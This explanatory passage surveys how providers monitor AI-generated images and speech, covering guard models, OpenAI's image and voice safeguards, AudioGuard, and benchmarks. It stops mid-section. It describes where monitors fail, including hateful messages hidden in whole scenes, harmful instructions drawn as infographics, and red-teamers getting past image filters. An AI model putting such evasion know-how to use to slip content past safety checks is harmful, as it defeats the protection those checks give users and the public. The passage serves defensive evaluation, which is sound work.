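Li and colleagues' detector worked well inside diffusion models for nudity and violence, but dangerous information may be harder to detect this way. A large language model has learned a great deal of chemistry, whereas an image generator may have learned only what chemistry diagrams look like. In that case, its activations might not differ between a hazardous procedure and a harmless one.

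### Converting the output to text

A provider can avoid most of these difficulties by turning the output into text. A captioning model describes the picture, OCR extracts any writing in it, and speech recognition transcribes any speech. The existing text monitor then checks the resulting text. This approach is the easiest to build because it doesn't require training on prohibited images or access to the generator. It also leaves a written record that staff can search.

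The drawback is that conversion can't add any information about whether the output is harmful, and it usually loses some. A result from information theory called the data-processing inequality makes this precise. Let H be whether the output is harmful, X the picture or recording, and T the text that the converter makes from it. The mutual information I(H; X), measured in bits, is the amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about H. The information in X and T together can be split up in two ways:

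I(H; X, T) = I(H; X) + I(H; T | X)

I(H; X, T) = I(H; T) + I(H; X | T)

The converter works only from X, so for anyone who already has X, the text reveals nothing further about H. That makes I(H; T | X) zero, and therefore

I(H; X) = I(H; T) + I(H; X | T) ≥ I(H; T)

The loss is the term I(H; X | T), which measures how much someone who had already read the text could still learn about harm from the picture or recording.

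Suppose a speech model produces many recordings of the sentence "I know where you live". Half are threats, and half are friendly replies to a dinner invitation. Anyone who listens can tell them apart by the tone of voice, so the recording provides one bit of information about harm, enough to decide between two equally likely answers. The transcript is always the same and provides none, so even a perfect text monitor could only guess. But if the model reads out a recipe for a toxin, an accurate transcript keeps almost all the information about harm.

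The inequality limits the best possible monitor, and real monitors fall well short of that limit. A text classifier with excellent training data may extract more information from a caption than a weak image classifier extracts from the pixels. Conversion to text can therefore work better in practice, especially when the harm is mostly in the words. The inequality also assumes that the converter receives only the output. If it also receives the user's request, the fair comparison is with an image monitor that receives the request too.

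For pictures, a lot depends on what the captioning model mentions. "A poster about chemistry" could be a correct caption for both a safety notice and a set of dangerous instructions. OCR could supply the wording but not the layout. A provider can improve the caption by asking the captioning model specific questions based on the provider's policy, but then that model is doing much of the judging.

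### Guard models for several media

A guard model is a separate model trained to judge whether content breaks a stated policy. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adapts Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts text, images, video and audio, into a guard model for all four. Such models convert pictures and sounds into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside words. The data-processing inequality applies to this conversion too, but the numbers can preserve much more than a short caption.

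OmniGuard produces a verdict, a list of the categories violated and a written explanation. It can also judge combinations of inputs. For example, the sentence "I want to fly" and a photograph of someone standing on a rooftop are each harmless, but together they may suggest a risk of suicide.

The training data consists of more than 210,000 labelled examples, many from existing collections. To produce the explanations, the developers gave larger models the correct verdicts and asked them to justify each one. One model covered text, another pictures and video, and a third sound. The developers then trained versions of OmniGuard with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to reproduce the verdicts, categories and explanations.

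On 15 benchmarks, the larger version of OmniGuard had the strongest overall results in every medium, and the smaller one often matched much bigger general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. However, one of the two audio-only benchmarks consists of written examples that the researchers converted to speech with software. A high score on it shows that OmniGuard can follow spoken words, but gives little evidence that it can use tone of voice, because an accurate transcript would contain nearly everything needed for the verdict.

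Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, object to transcripts because they omit a hostile tone and background sounds. They trained their guard model, which covers the same four media, in two stages on 181,000 examples. In the first stage, it learns to imitate reasoning that larger models wrote after being given the correct labels. In the second, it trains on hard cases, defined as those it gets right on only some of its repeated attempts.

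The guard judges both the user's request and the model's response, and each correct verdict earns half a point. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing. When both verdicts are correct, the reward is

R = 1 − β · tanh(ΔL)

where ΔL is the proportion by which the answer exceeds a target length and β sets the largest possible deduction. The deduction doesn't apply when either verdict is wrong, so the guard has no incentive to cut its reasoning short on cases it hasn't yet solved.

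The table gives average F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter version and for Qwen3-Omni, a larger general-purpose model. F1 combines precision p and recall r into a single number, 2pr / (p + r).

| What the model judges | Model | Text | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request or uploaded media | GuardReasoner-Omni | 82.0% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 86.0% |
| Request or uploaded media | Qwen3-Omni | 76.9% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 83.6% |
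| Model's response | GuardReasoner-Omni | 75.0% | 70.6% | not tested | 87.8% |
| Model's response | Qwen3-Omni | 68.8% | 63.3% | not tested | 85.6% |

Specialised training clearly helped with images and video. The 92.4% for images probably overstates how well the guard would do on unfamiliar material, because four of the five image benchmarks come from collections that also supplied training data. Audio scores varied widely around the average. The guard scored almost 100% on two sets of spoken adversarial requests but only 45% on MuTox, a set of recordings labelled for toxic speech.

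The main comparison also leaves out a text guard run on a transcript, which would take less compute, so it doesn't show how much the guard gains from processing the audio directly. It doesn't include guards built only for sound, such as AudioGuard, either.

Like precision, F1 falls when violations are rare, so benchmark scores can't predict performance in real use. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% has an F1 of 92% if half the items are violations. If only 1% are, the same monitor's F1 falls to 26%.

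### Pictures as questions and pictures as answers

A guard model that accepts images doesn't necessarily judge generated images. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a mushroom and asks how to poison someone with it. The guard needs the photograph to understand the request, but the response it judges is text. GuardReasoner-Omni's response scores are for cases like this, so the 70.6% in the images column measures how well it judges written responses to requests that include a picture.

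With an image generator, the request is often text and the response is a picture. A provider could still pass the finished picture to the same guard as if a user had uploaded it. The verdict would be most reliable for pictures that resemble the guard's training data, but generated pictures may differ from it, for example by containing distorted writing.

Among the video benchmarks, SafeSora is the closest to judging generated output, because it consists of prompts and the videos AI models made from them. GuardReasoner-Omni's F1 was 90% on UCF-Crime, which is surveillance footage, and 96% on XD-Violence, but only 58% on SafeSora, although SafeSora was also among its sources of training data. The benchmarks define harm differently, so the videos' origin can't explain the whole gap. Even so, a provider checking generated video shouldn't rely on the guard's average score.

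### Guards that take the policy as an input

A constitutional classifier learns its policy during training. If the policy changes, developers have to generate new examples and train the classifier again. A policy-adaptive guard instead receives the written policy along with each picture, so a museum and a children's website could use the same guard and get different verdicts on a painted nude. LlavaGuard, an open guard model for images, works this way.

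This flexibility is valuable for pictures because new training examples are so difficult to make. However, a guard may rely on what it learned in training instead of the policy it is given. For example, OmniGuard's formal definition includes policy guidelines as an input, but its developers trained it with one fixed instruction template and a predefined set of violation categories. It may therefore have learned those categories without learning to follow a new policy.

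A simple test is to change the rule while keeping the picture the same. If a policy that forbids medical photographs of wounds is changed to permit them, the verdict on such a photograph should change, but not the verdict on a photograph of a murder. A high score under one fixed policy can't show whether verdicts follow the rule.

### Explanations that don't match the picture

OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni explain their verdicts, which should help moderators check them. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined whether such explanations are true. They tested eight methods of producing explanations, using several underlying models, on four collections of pictures with text, mostly memes. The eight methods did not include OmniGuard or GuardReasoner-Omni.

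The researchers split each explanation into small visual claims, such as "a man is holding a sign", and checked each one against the picture. The visual evidence score is the share of claims that the picture supports. A model with 7 billion parameters that simply reasoned before giving its verdict scored between 73% and 81%, depending on the collection, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of its claims had no support. A version with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse, scoring between 69% and 81%.

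More accurate verdicts did not reliably come with better explanations. DeepEyes, a method that lets the model zoom in on parts of a picture, raised the larger model's accuracy on one collection from 60.5% to 75.4% but lowered its visual evidence score from 69.1% to 66.0%. Wang and colleagues found that models used such visual tools infrequently and often cropped too large an area. Most of the errors concerned fine details, such as an object's attributes or how two people in the picture relate to each other.

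An explanation can also describe the picture correctly but draw the wrong conclusion. Wang and colleagues looked for this in explanations without visual errors and counted three kinds of mistake. A guard may report a harm in acceptable content, miss a real harm, or correctly flag a picture but name the wrong target, such as women when a meme attacks a religious group. The first mistake was more common than the second. An ordinary accuracy test would also catch these two, because they produce wrong verdicts, but it would miss the third, where only the explanation is wrong.

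The way developers train these guards may contribute to the problem. The larger models that wrote the explanations for OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni were given the correct verdict beforehand, so they could write a plausible justification without examining the input closely. GuardReasoner-Omni's developers had another model audit the reasoning over three rounds. But the reward in its second stage depends only on the verdicts, the format and the length, so it does not penalize a false description of the picture if the verdicts are right.

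Wang and colleagues propose a reward that takes the description into account. During training, the model explains the same picture with and without visual tools such as cropping. It earns extra reward for using a tool only if the picture supports the resulting explanation better than the one written without it. They report that this improved visual grounding by about 20% over strong alternatives, with similar accuracy in the verdicts. If that is a relative gain, a visual evidence score of 70% would rise to 84%, and about one claim in six would still have no support in the picture. A moderator deciding whether to suspend an account would still need to look at the picture as well as the guard's explanation.

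## What happens when harmful instructions are drawn instead of written?

A monitor can get some details of a picture wrong and still recognise a wound or a naked body. It has less room for error with instructions in an image, because it has to read them. This was a minor problem when image generators could barely produce legible text. Current ones can fill a page with it, so a user whose question a text monitor would block can ask for the answer as an infographic.

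### What image models can now draw

*TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine image generators on 1,600 prompts for posters, slides, menus and other text-heavy pictures, some with more than 1,000 characters. One score measures how exactly the picture reproduces the required text, and another measures how much of the meaning it preserves, including which number belongs to which label. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the generators on English prompts.

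| Generator | Exact text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo (2025) | 53.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 (2026) | 70.8 | 99.0 |

GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, still departs from the required wording, but its mistakes rarely change the meaning. Z-Image-Turbo is an open-weight model, so people can run it without any provider's monitor. Open models do worse as the amount of text grows. In *UltraText Bench* (2026), the open model Qwen-Image-2512 scored 86.5 on the lightest text loads and 42.9 on the heaviest, while GPT-Image-2 stayed near the top of the scale throughout.

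TextCanvasBench gives the generator the text to draw, and someone who already has dangerous instructions gains little from a neater layout. A model that supplies the knowledge itself is a more serious risk. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode in which it can reason, search the web and turn a basic prompt into a researched picture. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) reported that OpenAI was promoting the product to professionals for accurate charts and scientific diagrams. In one example from *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), GPT-Image-2 turned an open-ended request into a biomedical infographic with several panels and dense, largely readable text.

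One good example doesn't show that such pictures are usually right. *IGenBench* (2026) checked infographics from ten models against lists of questions. GPT-Image-1.5, the predecessor of GPT-Image-2, passed 55% of the checks, but only 12% of its infographics were entirely correct. The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, passed 90% of the checks. Even at that rate, an infographic containing ten independent facts would be entirely correct only about 35% of the time. On natural-science illustrations, *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) scored GPT-Image-2 at 0.66 out of 1 for following instructions, the best of nine models, and 0.70 for precision. A single wrong quantity can ruin a laboratory procedure, so these errors offer some protection for now. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says the newer model is more accurate when a picture includes real-world information.

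Checking the prompt is also less useful when the model fills in the content itself. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce violations of every kind, then measured what share of the resulting violative pictures each check would have caught. The prompt check would have caught 77% in ordinary mode and 48% in thinking mode, while the check on the picture itself would have caught 87% and 77%. Thinking mode turned many more of the requests into safe pictures, so the remaining violations may have been harder to spot, but the prompt check's recall fell by 29 percentage points and the picture check's by only 10.

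### OpenAI's biology tests

A bioweapons expert judged a few pictures from Images 2.0 potentially helpful to a novice, which shows that the model can sometimes draw hazardous information correctly. The pictures don't show how often it does so, because OpenAI gives neither the number of prompts nor the share that succeeded. OpenAI also doesn't describe any test in which novices tried to follow the pictures, or any comparison with what they could have learned from written sources.

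OpenAI decided to apply the safeguards it would use for a model with "high" capability in biology, a level in its Preparedness Framework for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and a safety reasoning model checks everything users upload and everything the generator produces against that policy. The system card doesn't reproduce the policy, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether a recipe with a mistake that would make it fail counts as a violation.

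To test the monitor, OpenAI assembled 772 images "that fell into this risk category". It reports recall and precision comparable to those of its live text-based systems for biological risk, but gives no figures for either. A set of that size could measure recall quite well: if all 772 images broke the policy and the monitor caught 95% of them, the margin of error from sampling would be about 1.5 percentage points. But precision can't be measured on violations alone, because every flag would be correct. Either the set also contained acceptable pictures, such as ordinary biology posters, or OpenAI measured precision on something else.

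The comparison with text is also hard to interpret, because precision depends on the share of violations in a test set, and OpenAI doesn't give that share for either set. It also doesn't say who labelled the images, which languages appear in them or how many relied on a drawing instead of written steps. A monitor could do well on 772 pages of legible English and still miss a procedure shown mainly through arrows. OpenAI repeated the claim of comparable recall and precision for Images 2.5, but didn't give the size of that test set.

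OpenAI measured the capability of Images 2.5 with its language-model exams, with the answers drawn inside a picture. In April, OpenAI had found no evidence of meaningful cyber risk from Images 2.0, reasoning that an image model can't create and run code in a way that would scale up attacks. By September, it was testing for that risk directly with cybersecurity questions. Neither of the two new models crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

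A low score on these exams is hard to explain because the model may lack the knowledge, reason badly when it has to draw its working, or reach the right answer but garble it in the image. Grading only the final answer also leaves the rest of the image untested. A model could fail a virology exam and still draw an accurate diagram of one well-documented procedure, which is closer to what the expert had looked for in April. OpenAI still kept the biological safeguards as a precaution, which seems right because a final answer reveals little about a model's diagrams.

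In 2026 red-teamers found that commercial image generators could still produce pictures containing harmful instructions despite their safety filters, as *TYPO* (2026) reports.

### Early results on offensive words

Researchers first measured the problem using insults. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) had five image generators put offensive words on signs, T-shirts and similar objects. They then tried two detectors built for unsafe scenes, and a pipeline that extracted the writing with OCR and judged it with a text classifier called Detoxify. The table shows the share of pictures each method flagged.

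| Generator | Multiheaded Detector (scenes) | Stable Diffusion filter (scenes) | OCR and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 7% | 27% | 50% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| Infinity | 10% | 31% | 65% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
| FLUX | 16% | 46% | 91% |

The scene detectors missed most of the pictures. The pipeline did best on FLUX, the generator that rendered text most clearly. Detoxify flags all of these words in plain text, so the pipeline's misses arose earlier, when the word was drawn or transcribed. A small spelling error could make the software miss an insult that a person would still recognise. In some of the missed pictures, the generator may have garbled the word beyond recognition.

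Better spelling should therefore make OCR more useful, but even the 91% is probably too high. Kumar and colleagues kept only the 437 slurs, from a list of 2,954, that Detoxify scored above 0.9. The pipeline would probably catch a smaller share of the other 2,500 or so, because its classifier scores them lower even as plain text. The rates also cover only offensive words, so they don't measure how often each method would flag a harmless shop sign.

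ToxicBench, the benchmark from this work, combines the 437 words with 218 prompt templates, such as a small panda holding a sign. Besides testing detectors, it measures whether developers can stop a generator from writing offensive words without making its other writing worse. One measure is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn any short run of words in the picture into the requested word. After Kumar and colleagues retrained part of Stable Diffusion 3, this distance grew by 2.05 edits for offensive words and only 0.75 for harmless ones. But on a simpler measure of matching characters, scores fell more for harmless words (30 points) than for offensive ones (about 23).

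ToxicBench tests single insults, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a monitor can handle instructions. Detoxify detects abusive language. It could fail to flag a perfectly transcribed recipe for a toxin, because every word may be polite.

### Messages formed by a whole scene

OCR detects letters, but a picture can also form a word or symbol through the arrangement of a whole scene, such as the light and dark areas of a crowded street. People can often see the message at once, or after stepping back from the screen. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined 62 hateful words and symbols with 30 ordinary scenes to make 1,860 pictures. Three annotators judged that 1,571 of them conveyed the message. In about a third of these, the annotators noticed it only in a blurred or shrunken copy.

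The best of six moderation classifiers flagged 21% of the pictures with hidden hateful words and 25% of those with hidden hateful symbols. When the researchers showed it the messages openly, it flagged 70% and 85%. Nine vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, did worse. GPT-4o recognised every message shown openly but only about 2% of the words and 3% of the symbols hidden in scenes. None of the nine could reliably find even a single hidden digit from 0 to 9, so the main problem was failing to see the messages rather than failing to recognise them as hateful.

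Qu and colleagues trace the failure to the vision encoder, which converts a picture into lists of numbers for the rest of the model. They examined CLIP, an encoder that many open models use. CLIP gave similar numbers to pictures of the same scene whatever message they contained, and its attention went to objects such as a truck or red bricks instead of the larger shape. The researchers suggest that its training encouraged this, because CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, which usually describe the most obvious content. This account fits the open models well, but the researchers couldn't inspect the encoders inside commercial models such as GPT-4o.

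Later work suggests that the encoder is only part of the problem. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) left a version of CLIP unchanged and trained only small components on top of it. Using the original picture alone, their detector reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful pictures it catches and the share of harmless ones it passes, so guessing would score 50%. The numbers CLIP produces must therefore retain some information about the message, which ordinary moderation tools fail to use.

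Processing the picture first helps considerably. When Qu and colleagues blurred the pictures and increased their contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%. That test covered only hateful pictures, so a monitor that flagged every picture would also score well. Chen and Soydaner included scenes containing harmless digits, and fixed filters of this kind reached a balanced accuracy of at most about 60%. Their full detector makes seven versions of each picture, learns which to rely on and compares them with a library of known slurs and symbols. It reached 93.2%, catching about 96% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagging about 9% of the harmless ones. It is less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of symbol, and it can't detect a slogan that isn't in the library.

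Newer general-purpose models do little better without such help. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models by asking them to describe pictures, with a hint about the type of content to look for. The table shows how often models from two companies found English words and phrases in the pictures.

| Model | Words found | Phrases found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.3% | 11.4% |
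| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.1% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| People | 82.9% | 88.6% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest of the 11 models on words, and GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessors. The human figures come from only seven people and a sample of the pictures, but the gap between people and models is far too large for that to explain. Telling the models exactly what to look for didn't help much. A separate exercise had only four puzzles, in which people and models had to pick out every picture in a grid that contained a given word. People solved them 96% of the time, and the three models tested solved none. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

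Each model in the main test had one attempt and no tools, but a monitor can process the picture before judging it. In *SemVink* (2025), models found at most about 5% of hidden words and objects at full size and at least 91% after the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels. Shrinking failed when Chen and Soydaner tried it on a much smaller model, which found 2.7%. The same model found 98.2% when they showed it seven processed versions of each picture and counted a success if any version produced the right answer. That scoring is generous because a real monitor would have to choose among the answers without being told which was right.

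A scene can hold a slogan or a symbol in this way, but it has little room for a laboratory procedure. So the finding matters most for hate and propaganda, while small print and diagrams are the greater concern for dangerous instructions.

### What a monitor needs to read a diagram

An assembly diagram for a flat-pack bookcase might have no words except part labels such as "side panel", "back panel" and "top". Arrows show that the back panel slides into its groove before the top goes on. If someone reverses two of the arrows, the top goes on first and the back panel no longer fits. OCR returns the same labels for both versions, and an object detector finds the same parts. A monitor therefore has to judge the words and the drawing together to know what either version instructs the reader to do.

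Zhaoqianqian and colleagues swapped blocks of text within each of 24 pictures. The score for exact text changed by 0.2 points, while the score for the affected associations fell by 100 points. Image generators make similar mistakes on their own. One wrote the requested figures of 2.0% and 0.5% correctly but attached them to inflation instead of economic growth. The benchmark's evaluator could spot such errors because it had a checklist of what each picture was supposed to convey. A monitor has no checklist and must work out the meaning from the picture, so it helps to give it the user's request as well.

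Context can also change what words mean. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease on a hospital poster but can be a sexual remark about Asian people in another picture. OCR would return the same two words for both images.

The monitor also needs enough resolution. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can make pictures up to 2,000 pixels wide, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0, Codex Labs developer training service* (2026). If a monitor shrinks such a picture to 500 pixels wide, a label 20 pixels high becomes 5 pixels high and probably illegible. The monitor could instead cut a 2,000-pixel square picture into 16 tiles and read each at full size, but an arrow might then start in one tile and end in another. But words formed by a whole scene are easiest to find in a very small copy. A thorough monitor would look at the tiles, the whole picture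 and a small copy, which would take much more computing. A cascade would limit the extra computing, provided that its first check can recognise a page of instructions.

How well AI models read writing in images varies with the language and the style of lettering. In one of Pu and colleagues' tests of altered writing, GPT-4o read all 107 English sentences and none of the 107 Chinese ones. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that models typically identified fewer than 5% of altered Chinese idioms and no more than 20% of altered English words, though people could read them every time. OpenAI says that Images 2.0 can write in multiple languages, so a test in English covers only part of what its monitor has to read. A provider could block any writing that its monitor can't read, but that would also block a lot of decorative lettering and imitation handwriting.

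Finally, the monitor needs expertise in the subject, because a dangerous procedure may differ from a harmless one in a single ingredient or temperature. A monitor could avoid judging accuracy by blocking every picture of a forbidden procedure, accurate or not, but it would still need enough expertise to recognise the procedure when the picture doesn't name it. OpenAI describes the models that review conversations afterwards as having high biological capabilities. It doesn't say how capable the safety reasoning model is in biology, although that model determines whether the user sees the picture.

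## How is generated speech and other sound monitored?

Spoken instructions are easier to check than drawn ones because speech recognition transcribes the words in order, and a text monitor can then check the transcript. But a transcript leaves out the tone of voice, whose voice it is, and how old the speaker sounds. It also usually omits sounds that aren't speech, such as a scream or a gunshot.

A monitor has to consider the voice and the words together, because the combination can be harmful even when each is acceptable on its own. For example, a well-known financial journalist might license her voice for an audiobook, and an actor might read "I've put my own savings into this fund" in an advert. Generating the actor's line in the journalist's voice would produce a fake endorsement. Similarly, an audiobook service might allow a child's voice for fairy tales and an adult's voice for an explicit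 novel, but never a child's voice for the novel.

### OpenAI's safeguards in 2024

Most of the safeguards OpenAI described for GPT-4o's voice mode in August 2024 relied on transcripts. OpenAI's existing moderation model checked transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's reply, and the system blocked replies in certain high-severity categories. Another check screened for requests for erotic or violent speech. OpenAI noted that it hadn't designed this check for nonverbal sounds such as moans, screams or gunshots.

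One safeguard for GPT-4o examined the sound itself. OpenAI allowed the model to speak only in a few preset voices, which the company had created with actors. In testing, the model had on rare occasions begun to imitate the user's voice, sometimes after the user sent a short, barely audible message from a noisy place. OpenAI therefore built a classifier that compared the model's voice with the chosen preset during generation and blocked the output if they didn't match.

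In OpenAI's tests, the classifier had 100% recall and precision of 96% in English and 95% in other languages. Recall covers only "meaningful" departures from the preset voice, and OpenAI doesn't report the number of clips or the share that contained a departure. Precision in real use was probably lower, because departures were rare. OpenAI acknowledged that the system cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

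Checking for one known voice is fairly easy, because the classifier doesn't have to identify whom another voice resembles. The choice of voices widened in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced custom voices and telephone support for outside developers. A classifier can still check that a model keeps to the voice a developer has chosen, but, as with edited photographs, it can't determine whether the person being imitated agreed to it.

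OpenAI tested GPT-4o's refusals by converting written test questions to speech and grading a transcript of each spoken reply. The spoken replies were safe almost every time, as the model's text replies were, so its refusal training carried over to speech. The transcripts couldn't show whether a reply sounded seductive or threatening. OpenAI also saw anecdotal signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe.

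### GPT-Live

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is a full-duplex model, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Older voice models waited for the user to finish a turn, which gave a monitor a natural point to check that turn. In a full-duplex conversation, the user may change the subject while the model is still answering the previous question.

OpenAI's system checks both the user's speech and the model's during live calls. It can redirect the reply, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. In conversations about biological or chemical weapons, it can also degrade the service for users who repeatedly abuse it.

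A range of responses is useful when the evidence is incomplete. A provider can steer a conversation on weak evidence, since doing so wrongly does little harm to a user asking about chemistry homework. It can require much stronger evidence to end a call, because wrongly hanging up on someone in distress could do real harm. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds it uses.

The provider can't rely on the voice model alone to interrupt when needed. In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) played monologues to five families of full-duplex models, changing one sentence at a time so that the speaker addressed the model, made a false claim or mentioned a danger. The models responded far more reliably to being addressed, or to silence, than to false claims or dangers.

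### Testing GPT-Live on spoken requests

OpenAI tested GPT-Live on two sets of prompts. The production set comes from recordings that users had agreed to share. For the synthetic set, OpenAI wrote difficult requests based on its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind the older Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the maximum.

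| Category | Production: older model | Production: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: older model | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
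| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The gains in the synthetic test are large, but the comparison favours GPT-Live. OpenAI built the production set around cases that the older models had handled badly, and aimed the synthetic set at their likely weaknesses. A new model that was no safer overall but made different mistakes would also look better on these cases.

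The emotional reliance score improved on synthetic prompts but not on production ones. There it fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which was not a statistically significant change. OpenAI says real conversations often have longer histories and more ambiguous context. Those features probably matter more for emotional reliance than for a direct request for illegal advice.

It is unclear how much of either test involved sound. The synthetic test used audio as input. For the production set, OpenAI transcribed the users' recordings before it generated the replies, and it doesn't say whether GPT-Live received the recordings or only the transcripts. It also doesn't say whether the grader in either test received the replies as sound or text. If the grader received text, as in most of the GPT-4o tests, neither score covers the tone of the replies.

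These scores also measure the safety of the model's answers, not the accuracy of the live monitor. OpenAI reports no recall, false-positive rate or exposure window for the checks that can interrupt a conversation. Its red teamers tested child-like voices, impersonation and audio distortions, but with the system's outer safeguards switched off.

### How AudioGuard combines voice and words

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a monitor that uses both voice and words. It divides the work between two paths that can run at the same time.

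One path, SoundGuard, analyses the audio waveform directly. It adds a small classifier to an existing network designed to tell speakers apart. The classifier gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of more than 6,000 public figures, for a child's voice, and for harmful sounds such as gunfire, distress and forced entry. SoundGuard can't recognise someone whose voice isn't on the list, such as the user's sister, so it offers little protection against impersonation of private individuals.

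The other path, ContentGuard, transcribes the speech and passes the text to TextGuard, a small language model trained to recognise 15 kinds of harmful content. To prepare TextGuard for transcription errors, Kang and colleagues converted training text to speech and back. This raised its accuracy on the benchmark's speech clips from 90.2% to 93.6%.

AudioGuard then applies rules to the two sets of scores. A rule for sexual content in a child's voice could be

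φ = [s ≥ τ₁] · [c ≥ τ₂]

where s is the score for a child's voice, c is the score for sexual content, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so the rule applies only when both scores reach their thresholds. The scores below are invented, and both thresholds are 0.5.

| Recording | s | c | φ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice, fairy tale | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1 · 0 = 0 | Allow |
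| Adult's voice, explicit novel | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0 · 1 = 0 | Allow |
| Child's voice, explicit novel | 0.82 | 0.64 | 1 · 1 = 1 | Block |

Averaging the scores would be a mistake here. The fairy tale averages 0.51, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it merely because the child's voice is so easy to recognise. Anthropic can average its probe and classifier scores because both estimate the same thing, whereas SoundGuard and TextGuard measure different things.

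However, a mistake in either path can make the rule miss a violation. If each path detects its part of the violation 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the rule catches only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of violations.

Rules can also use a single score, for example to flag any gunshot, and can send a recording to a human reviewer instead of blocking it. A provider can change the rules without retraining either path. A voice-cloning company might screen for the voices of public figures, while a podcast platform that hosts those people would check only what is said.

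### How well AudioGuard works

Kang and colleagues also built a benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, with more than 13,000 English recordings and translated versions in 16 other languages. It includes harmless recordings that are hard to classify, such as sirens in films. The table shows accuracy on three parts of this benchmark and four outside benchmarks. For recordings with speech, an answer counts as correct only if it is right about both the voice and the content.

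| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench: speech | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| AudioSafetyBench: other sounds | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| AudioSafetyBench: ElevenLabs voices | 89.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% |
| Nemotron-Audio | 91.3% | 90.0% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 89.3% | 86.2% | 82.9% |
| Omni-SafetyBench | 74.3% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| AdvWave | 95.3% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

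AudioGuard's large lead on speech comes mainly from recognising voices. When Kang and colleagues scored only whether the content was safe, AudioGuard was right on 93.6% of the speech clips and Gemini 3 on 93.4%. The joint score also required the general-purpose models to name the celebrity in an exact format. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, and it refused in 98% of the relevant tests. If GPT-Audio has similar training, part of its low score reflects a privacy rule rather than an inability to tell voices apart.

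The choice of cases also favours AudioGuard. Of the unsafe recordings, its developers kept only those that ordinary transcript moderation had missed, so the benchmark focuses on the weakness their waveform path is meant to address. They discarded any recording on which their three annotators disagreed, which removes borderline cases. On the outside benchmarks, AudioGuard beat the better of these two rivals by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

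Some of the published figures are inconsistent. AudioGuard's joint accuracy on the ElevenLabs recordings is 89.0%, but its accuracy on the sound alone is 79.0%, and a system can't get both parts right more often than it gets one of them right. The evidence still supports using a separate detector for voices and sounds, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Performance also varies by language. TextGuard was trained only on English examples, and its F1 score was 86% in English, 69% in French and 56% in Hindi. It scored higher in all three languages than the same model without safety training, but a provider serving Hindi speakers would need something better.

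AudioGuard took an average of 1.4 seconds per recording, compared with 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3 and 2.5 seconds for GPT-Audio. The comparison is uneven because AudioGuard ran on a local graphics processor, while the other two times include sending data over the internet. A delay of 1.4 seconds is acceptable for a podcast upload but long for a live conversation, given that GPT-4o could reply in about a third of a second on average in 2024.

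### When the transcript is slightly wrong

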